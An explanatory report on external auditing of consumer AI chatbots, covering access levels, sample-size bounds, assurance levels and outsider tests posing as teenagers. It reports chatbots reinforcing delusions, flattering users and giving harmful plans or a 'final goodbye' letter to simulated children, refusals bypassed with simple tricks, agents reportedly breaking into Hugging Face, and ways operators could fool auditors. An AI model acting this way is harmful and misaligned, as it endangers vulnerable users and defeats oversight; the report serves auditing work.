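# External Audits of Consumer AI Products and the Lack of Practical Routes to Them

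## What is an external audit of a consumer AI product?

In an external audit of a consumer AI product, a body independent of the company behind it examines whether the product does what the company says it should or what the law requires. The product may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a companion app that people talk to like a friend, or a chatbot inside some other service. The company that offers the product to the public is its operator, whether or not it built the language model that generates the replies. Outside auditors have long examined company accounts, aircraft and medical devices, but auditing chatbots is new, and people in the field still use "audit" to mean quite different things.

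Suppose an ordinary chat app remembers past conversations and is open to teenagers, and its operator claims that it directs users who mention suicide to crisis help. OpenAI made a similar claim in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain. What would an outsider need to confirm the claim about the hypothetical app?

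An external audit of a consumer AI product has to test the operator's claim for all users, including a fifteen-year-old who has used the app every evening for three months. Anyone can open the app, type a sentence about wanting to die and see whether a hotline number comes back. It probably would. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 17 chatbots and 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. But this quick check covers only one message, from a new account, on one day. Most of the work of an audit is testing the rest of the operator's claim, and it begins with establishing what the app consists of.

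### The product and the model inside it

Suppose the fifteen-year-old writes that she can't see the point of going on. Before her message reaches a model, the app checks her account to decide whether she gets the adult or the teenage version. ChatGPT bases this partly on a prediction of her age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals it uses, which include how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the prediction can change later, which can turn an adult account into a teenage one.

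Next the app combines her message with hidden instructions from the operator (the system prompt) and anything saved in memory from earlier chats. The model receives this text and generates a reply, perhaps using tools such as web search. Filters, often small models that sort text into categories (classifiers), scan the conversation and may block the reply or trigger a warning. The interface then shows her the reply, with or without a button for calling a helpline. The operator can update any of these layers at any time, possibly without announcing it.

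Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes an arrangement of this kind. Anthropic trains Claude to respond with care to people at risk and adds guidance in the system prompt. When a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts, a banner offers helplines. A rule also limits the service to adults. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the model. Anthropic ran its published evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of longer conversations. These results are useful to a developer, but they measure the model's behavior rather than that of the service people use.

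Researchers often test through an API, a programming interface that sends text to the model without most of the product around it, and the results can differ from what users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the chat window for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving somewhat worse in the chat window. Because the difference varied in size and direction between models, an auditor could not simply apply a correction to API results.

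The results also depended on when the model was tested. Through the same API endpoint, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, but by October the balance had reversed. The study is small, its human graders agreed only moderately, and OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A larger comparison had similar results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Some tests showed no gap, but on a test of sycophancy (siding with users whatever they have done), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. Adding the chat products'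 leaked or published system prompts did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each company served exactly the same model both ways, so model differences may explain part of the gap. An auditor without the operator's help could not confirm this either.

Both teams also excluded memory to keep the comparison clean, so they did not test the layer that matters most for the invented app. A tester with a fresh account would not see how memory can protect people or how it may harm them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in a later chat. In the company's internal tests across several conversations, these notes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. Kirgis and colleagues, however, suspect that memory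 helps to reinforce delusions.

Testing the layers one at a time is also not enough. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. Each part may have worked roughly as its maker intended. Few existing measures would catch this kind of failure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

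### What makes an examination an audit

*Auditing large language models* (2023) defines auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an organisation's actions or properties, and of reporting the outcome to those concerned. For a consumer product this comes to five parts:

- an auditor who is independent of the operator;
- a claim or a legal rule to check;
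- audit criteria, the written requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence;
- the evidence itself;
- a conclusion that the auditor reports to someone.

Davis and colleagues draw similar conditions from aerospace and add that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement. The hypothetical operator's claim is about an app, so results from the model's API can't establish whether it is true.

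An audit's criteria can be hard to define, such as what counts as "directing" someone to crisis help. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used a simulated teenage girl, Grok gave her two crisis lines and, in the same reply, assured her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. A criterion that checks only for a phone number would pass that reply. Timing is another problem. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Kirgis and colleagues found about the same overall referral rate in ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, but the older model's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while the newer model's increased towards the end.

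The choice of conversations can greatly change an audit's result. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real logs instead of scripts. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them elsewhere in 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Logs of delusional spirals don't represent ordinary use, so this does not refute the near-perfect score from the 17 chatbots. But an operator and a critic could honestly quote different results.

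*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness. To avoid a similar dispute over the invented app, someone would have to write down in advance which messages count as a mention of suicide, how soon the referral must come, what the reply must not contain, and whether the app must still meet these requirements after three months of use.

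Several related activities can contribute to an audit but are not audits themselves. An evaluation tests how a model or product behaves, and *Audit Cards* (2025) treats it as the assessment an auditor runs within the more formal process. Internal testing is done by the operator, so even careful internal testing is not an external audit. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. It can prove that a product sometimes gives a terrible answer, but by itself it does not show how often. Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, often based on an audit. A regulator's investigation usually starts with a suspected breach of the law, may include an order for an audit, and can end in a penalty.

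"Assurance" is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. One auditor might read two hundred test chats and another might inspect a year of records, and both might conclude that the operator's claim holds, but with very different degrees of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "assurance" for the whole activity, because "audit" sounds punitive.

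### What the auditor can see

The terms black-box and white-box access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI audits and adds its own term, outside-the-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activations as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, training data, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff.

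*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. In March 2026, for example, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude through accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The testers used both the app and the website, on free and paid plans, with memory on and off. Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when the testers pushed back.

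Casper and colleagues point out that such a test cannot examine a filter separately from the rest of the system. If the invented app missed a cry for help, an outsider could not tell whether the classifier had failed or the model had not followed its instructions.

White-box access would be of limited help here because the weights contain nothing about the app's memory or age settings. Neumann and Singh note that the software around even an openly available model can remain a black box. For a consumer product, outside-the-box material such as logs and internal procedures probably matters more. Logs could show how often real teenagers received a referral, subject to strict privacy protection. Some claims can only be checked with this material. For example, Anthropic states in its published protocol on suicidal ideation that it keeps internal procedures for safety concerns raised in user reports,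 and nobody can test those procedures from a chat window.

### What an audit pathway consists of

Auditability is how far a product's design, records and terms let an outsider reach a justified conclusion about it. The outsider also needs a usable way to carry out the audit, called an audit pathway, which has five elements.

1. Permission from the operator, or a legal right to proceed without it. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid the automated browsing on which their method depends.
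2. Access that fits the claim. For the invented app this means at least long-running teenage accounts with memory on, and preferably logs.
3. Criteria that the auditor and the operator can both read beforehand.
4. Protection for the auditor against lawsuits and account suspension. Someone who tests the app has to pose as a suicidal minor, which is just the sort of behaviour that might get an account closed. A promise or legal rule that gives good-faith researchers this protection is a safe harbour.
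5. Someone with a duty to receive the result, such as a regulator. Without that, the operator can ignore an unwelcome finding.

Most consumer AI products have no general pathway of this kind. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products, and that companies which allowed more usually did so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Their own proposal covers developers of the most advanced models but not companies that only deploy models built by others, which could well include the operator of the invented app. During 2026 some laws, including California's Adam's Law, began to create partial pathways. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveys these efforts alongside federal bills,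 executive actions and industry plans. The group's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly built scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

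## What would an auditor need to see and do?

An auditor checking the invented app's claim about crisis referrals would need a product that stays the same long enough to test, accounts that resemble those of real users, a very large number of conversations, the operator's records, and the freedom to publish the result. Each guards against a different way a careful audit could still reach the wrong answer.

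### The version that users get

The auditor first has to know which version of the product they are testing, which is surprisingly hard to tell from the outside. To compare chat windows with APIs, Wang and colleagues had to match each chat product to an API model using documentation, public release information and the names shown on screen. The API label for GPT-5.4 included a date, but the one for GPT-5.3 ended in "latest", so OpenAI could change the model behind it and keep the name. For ChatGPT, switching between the API and the chat window changed scores about as much as switching between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

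The operator should identify every layer of the product (the model, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the memory and age settings) and keep a dated list of changes. Otherwise the auditor may average results from two different versions, or publish a verdict on a version that no longer exists. Kirgis and colleagues saw behaviour reverse within two months on an endpoint that OpenAI provides specifically so that outsiders can evaluate ChatGPT's chat model.

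An operator can't freeze a live app for months, since it may have to fix a dangerous fault. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when one of them changes materially. The invented app's operator would then warn the auditor before changing a filter, and the auditor would rerun a core set of tests. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

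The operator might also show the auditor a better-behaved version than users get, even without intending to deceive. For example, the test copy might include a new classifier that only a tenth of users have so far. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where the model stays the same while prompts, filters, memory or the routing between models change around it, sometimes only for some users or at certain times of day. An operator could also deliberately mislead the auditor by recognising the auditor's account and sending its messages to a more cautious model. Casper and colleagues describe another trick, in which a developer who knows the test questions corrects the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

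To guard against special treatment by the operator, the auditor should test the live service, keep the questions secret, and repeat some of them through ordinary accounts that the operator can't link to the audit. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would produce, the operator should explain why.

The test accounts matter as much as the product version. Wang and colleagues used eleven new accounts, with memory off and a fresh browser for every trial, and their ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan. That suited their question, but a fifteen-year-old with three months of saved conversations uses a rather different product. The auditor of the invented app would need accounts registered to teenagers and adults, including some adult accounts whose messages read like a teenager's, with memory on and off and with short and long histories. Otherwise they could miss a safeguard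 that works on the first evening but no longer works by the ninetieth. An outsider can't quickly produce a three-month-old account, but the operator could create one with an invented history. The auditor should compare a few of these with accounts that have aged naturally.

The auditor also has to test how the parts work together, and there is little established practice to copy. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine system integration, meaning how components, systems and their surroundings interact, and found 58. They sorted the connections into three types, which are easy to find in the invented app:

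- Between components: does the result of the age check reach the crisis classifier in a form it can use?
- Between the system and its environment: does a distressed teenager notice the helpline button, and does the number work in her country?
- Between separate AI systems: what happens to the app when the company that supplies its model updates that model?

About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. One study claimed to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the model. Few documents covered the third type of connection well, and those that did usually assessed the supplier's model and the finished product separately. The review misses two years of work because Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, but it suggests that an auditor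 of the invented app would have to devise many of the tests.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the auditor runs *n* test conversations in which a user mentions suicide, and the app gives a proper referral every time. How high could the true failure rate still be?

If the app fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so the auditor solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*. The last column below applies this bound to a very large service with a million such conversations a day.

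| Clean test conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations with no failures. If one fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. The 2026 study of 17 chatbots found a referral in all 2,550 conversations, but it averaged only 150 conversations per chatbot, so any one of them could still have a failure rate of 2%.

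Collecting 30,000 conversations through the chat window would be slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries in three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, 30,000 single messages would take 25 days. The same number of 20-turn conversations would take 500 days, and the operator would almost certainly have changed the product by then. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste each message into the chat window by hand, which would not be feasible at this scale. The auditor would need the operator to raise the limits.

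The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an auditor rewords the same ten scripts 30,000 times, the result is closer to ten trials than to 30,000. The bound covers only the mix of users that the auditor tested, so a claim about teenagers with memory switched on needs its own 30,000 conversations.

The auditor would also need to check the grading. An app that fails once in 10,000 conversations would produce about three failures in a test of 30,000. A grader that is wrong 1% of the time would mislabel about 300 of those conversations, so a person would have to reread everything it flagged. Any failures the grader passed would still be missed, because nobody would reread them.

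Real conversations would solve part of this problem. A service with a million relevant conversations a day generates 30,000 of them in about 43 minutes, and they show what teenagers actually write rather than what an auditor imagines. Casper and colleagues warn that the way testers design their inputs biases black-box results, and logs are a good check on that bias. But if the operator hands over only the conversations that its crisis classifier flagged, the auditor never sees the ones it missed, which are probably the most important. The sample therefore has to include unflagged conversations. Since mentions of suicide are rare among those, the auditor would need to search a great many private chats, preferably with software that runs on the operator's systems and reports only counts and redacted extracts.

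### Records, staff and publication

An operator that tests its product before release may publish only the flattering results. An auditor who can read all the results can detect this, rerun a sample of the tests, and spend their own time on areas the operator neglected. Internal reports also show how the company responded to bad results. If the invented app's staff found in a test that it made referrals less often after forty messages, and the company released it anyway, an auditor should report that, but couldn't learn it by chatting with the app.

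Incident records cover failures too rare or brief for a test to catch. If the crisis classifier was offline for six hours in March, tests in April would not reveal the outage. The records should include complaints from users and parents as well as technical faults, so the auditor can see whether the operator recognized when similar complaints formed a pattern.

Interviews help auditors detect procedures that exist only on paper. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who is responsible for what, how staff produce the documents and what incentives the writers had. For the invented app, the most useful person to interview may be whoever handles user reports of worrying conversations on a Saturday night.

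Finally, the auditor needs to be free to publish, or the operator can withhold a bad result. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Their own scheme gives the company a structured chance to correct factual errors. The public version can leave out sensitive details, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. For the invented app, those details might include users' data and anything that would help someone get around the filters, but the operator should not be able to change the conclusion.

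### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an audit can't be rigorous if the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Nobody can try every possible input to a language model, so testers rely on their own sense of what might go wrong, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but can't guarantee that none does without further assumptions. (The 3/*n* bound rests on such an assumption, namely that future conversations will resemble the tested ones.)

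Black-box tests also reveal little about why a chatbot failed. An auditor can ask the chatbot why it left out the hotline, but a language model's account of its own reasoning tends not to match what produced the answer. The tests also do little to help with repairs, because training the model on the failed examples may leave the underlying problem in place.

With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal mathematics to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a bad answer, instead of guessing. They can train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities. They can also study its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box tester could only collect conversations in which it didn't seem to. If a white-box tester found that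 the activations contained no usable trace of the user's politics, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to adapt to. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

White-box attacks would add little to an audit of the invented app. They are especially good at finding worst-case inputs, but these are often strings of text that look like gibberish, which a distressed teenager won't type. The auditor mainly wants to know how often the app responds badly to ordinary messages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box tests work on any model regardless of its internal design and carry fewer risks than deeper access. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says the access needed depends on what the auditor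 is trying to find out. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, but judging what a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require much more access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested experimentally whether more data or computing power could make up for a lack of access to the model. Debates about audits tend to focus on that access. The paper was partly a response to the outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in which the investigators could not query the main model involved.

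In each experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor and answer an audit question about a target model. They varied three resources: access to the target, data (the number of queries or transcripts), and compute (the size of the probe). Access ranged from the target's final output, to the numerical scores behind it, to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

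The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, each trained on synthetic data with five input features. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With medium-sized and large probes, adding queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

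The second task was to catch a cheating developer. For each query to one of 1,500 similar classifiers, the developer either reported the model's real response or substituted its response to a different, carefully chosen input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how well it separated honest responses from manipulated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. On average across the data and compute budgets, adding the numerical score raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of only about 0.7 with every layer visible. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

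In the third task, the probe had to detect lies in the output of four openly available language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The training examples came from a public collection in which the models had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. On the same scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers, but only 0.06 with it.

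On average, however, extra transcripts could not fully make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results also varied by model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, and on Mistral's model extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

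These high scores did not carry over to new kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. More training data often slightly lowered the scores on other kinds of lies, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor who calibrated a lie detector on past failures could therefore be badly overconfident about its ability to detect new ones.

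It is unclear how much of this applies to a consumer product. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny compared with a chatbot, and their data are artificial. The third task uses real language models but benchmark transcripts, and none of the experiments covers auditing a system prompt, filters or memory. The charts of trade-offs between resources use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate how well an auditor would do. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves don't represent all audit tasks, and they leave logs and documents for future work.

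The pattern is still useful. The claim about crisis referrals resembles the fairness task because it concerns outputs, so an auditor negotiating with the operator should probably ask for more conversations before asking for the weights. A suspicion that the operator is doctoring the answers resembles the second task, where outputs from one channel were useless. But an app's auditor can also open an ordinary account and compare its answers with those the operator provides, which wasn't possible in the probe.

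### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most advanced models, and they want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single product. Some of their concerns, such as secret training runs, barely apply to an operator that rents its model. But the risks they say an audit should cover include emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so the levels can be adapted to the invented app.

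An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, by the paper's very uncertain estimate. The auditor tests several versions of the system through an API, can switch the safety classifiers on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. For the invented app, this could show whether the model or the filter caused a missing referral. The auditor would still take most of the operator's statements on trust. The auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing found no failure to refer users to help, but that conclusion would soon be out of date.

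AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor now relies mainly on direct evidence. They see part of the model's internals, reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, read records of past incidents, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the model under test is the one in use. For the invented app, they could report that the operator's published referral rate was accurate, that it had not selected only its best results, and that staff followed the written procedure in the cases examined. They could still miss problems in records they didn't sample, or a determined effort to hide something. This level seems the closest match for the claim about crisis referrals, although the audit would also need aged teenage accounts and samples of real conversations, which the paper doesn't list for this level.

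At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditor works with the company for several years. The auditor has white-box access to all models, can examine any system or decision, and monitors the company continuously. Certificates lapse automatically after important changes, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. The invented app's auditor would know within hours that an update had weakened the crisis filter, and could warn the public that the old conclusion no longer held. Only sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, should escape notice.

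At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company has ample resources and is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect premises without warning, verify the hardware and use logs that nobody can alter undetected. This level is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. For the invented app, auditors would have to prove that the operator isn't running a second, laxer version for real users. That seems excessive for a claim about hotline referrals, and ordinary test accounts would catch the cruder forms of this trick much more cheaply.

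In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, at a cost of several million dollars a year. The operator of a small companion app could be unable to afford even the lowest level. An operator that rents its model may also be unable to grant the access that the higher levels require, because its supplier owns the weights and training records. Only about a quarter of the documents reviewed by Davis and colleagues discussed the direct involvement of outside vendors.

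### Giving access without causing leaks

Operators have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access. Trade secrets can leak from an auditor's laptop, and a list of the phrases that defeat a crisis filter would be dangerous if misused. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to match each kind of access to the security risks it creates. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with funding from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

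The result is an access-risk matrix. Its rows list kinds of access, ranging from sending queries, to reading configuration settings and test results, to altering the model's weights. Its columns list possible harms: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing of safety controls, weaponisation, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that stays open after the audit ends. Most cells carry a severity rating, and the rest are marked not applicable. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack easier, and "low" means it contributes little. The ratings are intended as indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

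Every kind of access carries some risk. Even plain querying has a "high" risk rating for bypassing safety controls, because anyone who can send messages can look for a jailbreak. The ability to alter weights is the most dangerous overall, with "high" ratings for tampering, safety bypass, weaponisation and lingering access.

This is fairly good news for audits of consumer products. The auditor of the invented app needs to read the system prompt and safety settings but doesn't need to alter weights, and the matrix has no "high" rating in the row for those documents. Internal test results get one "high", for accidental exposure, and ordinary precautions can reduce that risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend access limited to the task, passwords that expire automatically, secure environments from which the auditor can't export data, and contracts that require data to be destroyed afterwards.

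Casper and colleagues describe similar arrangements, in which an auditor can run white-box tests remotely through a special interface without holding a copy of the weights, or work in a secure room at the company's offices. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person, and that financial auditors handle secrets under contracts and professional rules.

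Some of these precautions can conflict with the purpose of an audit. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers review patterns in the auditor's queries and that both sides share responsibility for logging and reviewing sessions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the company can't observe the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse.

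The matrix also covers risks to the company's models and secrets but has no row for users' conversations, which is a large gap for consumer products. For the invented app, the most sensitive material an auditor could ask for is a fifteen-year-old's messages about wanting to die, and a leak would put the teenager at risk. NTIA does list privacy as one of the three main risks of outside access, alongside security and researchers' legal liability. It suggests collecting less data, obscuring sensitive details before storing them, and vetting researchers first.

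Technology may eventually let an auditor analyse such records without reading them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside protected hardware, so neither side has to reveal its material to the other. By January 2026 the two organisations had used it only on small systems that were not in public use.

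## What can outsiders learn without the company's help?

Anyone can open an account and test a product. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users usually have only black-box access. That has still been enough to get toys taken off the market and supply evidence for a lawsuit. Outsiders can prove that a product fails, but they can seldom tell how often users encounter the failure, because only the operator has access to users' conversations.

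### Posing as a teenager

A test persona is an invented user with an age, a history and a problem. The tester registers a matching account, sends prepared messages, saves every reply, and has graders sort the replies by written rules. The account looks like any other customer's to the operator, so the protections tied to the account should switch on.

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, published a test of this kind on ChatGPT. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, its researchers created accounts for three imaginary 13-year-olds in the United States. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers sent 20 prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours. Associated Press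 journalists reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and reported, in an article on PBS, that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then supplied a detailed, personal plan for it.

To get a larger sample, CCDH sent each of its 60 prompts through the API 20 times, which produced 1,200 responses. Graders judged 638 of them (53%) harmful, according to *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the study. For eating disorders, the share was 66%.

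The 53% figure comes from API calls rather than a 13-year-old's account, so any protection that depended on the account could not have worked. The 1,200 responses also came from only 60 prompts, each run 20 times, which puts the margin of error somewhere between about 3 and 13 percentage points either way. It would be about 3 if the responses were all independent, and about 13 if ChatGPT treated each prompt the same way every time, because the sample would then effectively be 60.

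OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising parental controls, limits on high-risk content and protection against emotional dependence. Common Sense Media tested those promises by posing as teenagers in crisis, and in October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused sexual roleplay and had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking. But it still invited users to keep talking in other ways, even in a crisis, and it failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense Media treats as red lines. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work.

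CCDH released a second study, *Safety Not Found*, in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% once the researchers used simple tricks to get round refusals. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for one imaginary 13-year-old. The 41% isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 53%, because the earlier figure came from the API and the newer one from a different test.

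CCDH's most useful finding may be that OpenAI almost always failed to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, despite having promised to do so. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) adds that alerts varied across four countries. Testers can check whether an alert arrived, so this result depends much less on anyone's idea of a harmful reply, although OpenAI could still dispute which conversations should have triggered one. No test of the API could have revealed the missing alerts. CCDH says its 2025 research is now helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents.

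### Talking for longer

Many failures don't show up in the first few messages. To find them, a tester can improvise for an hour or have another language model play the user. Kirgis and colleagues used Kimi K2, an openly available model, and told it to act as a "seeker" drawn to strange ideas. To record how each conversation developed, research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, such as pushing back or reinforcing a delusion, and scored each from 1 to 3 for strength.

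Such a record can reveal failures that an average hides. ChatGPT-5 scored a mean of only 0.28 per turn for escalating the user's emotions or story, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44, so a few conversations went much worse than the rest. The method's obvious weakness is that simulated users can behave unrealistically. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently still typing. A real person in crisis would probably not have done this, though it's fair to criticise ChatGPT-5 for responding encouragingly throughout without questioning the story.

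AI toys are well suited to testing through long conversations because a tester can buy the whole product and talk to it as a child would. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, surveys toy safety every year and added AI toys in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests of products including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. The bear held lengthy conversations about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys.

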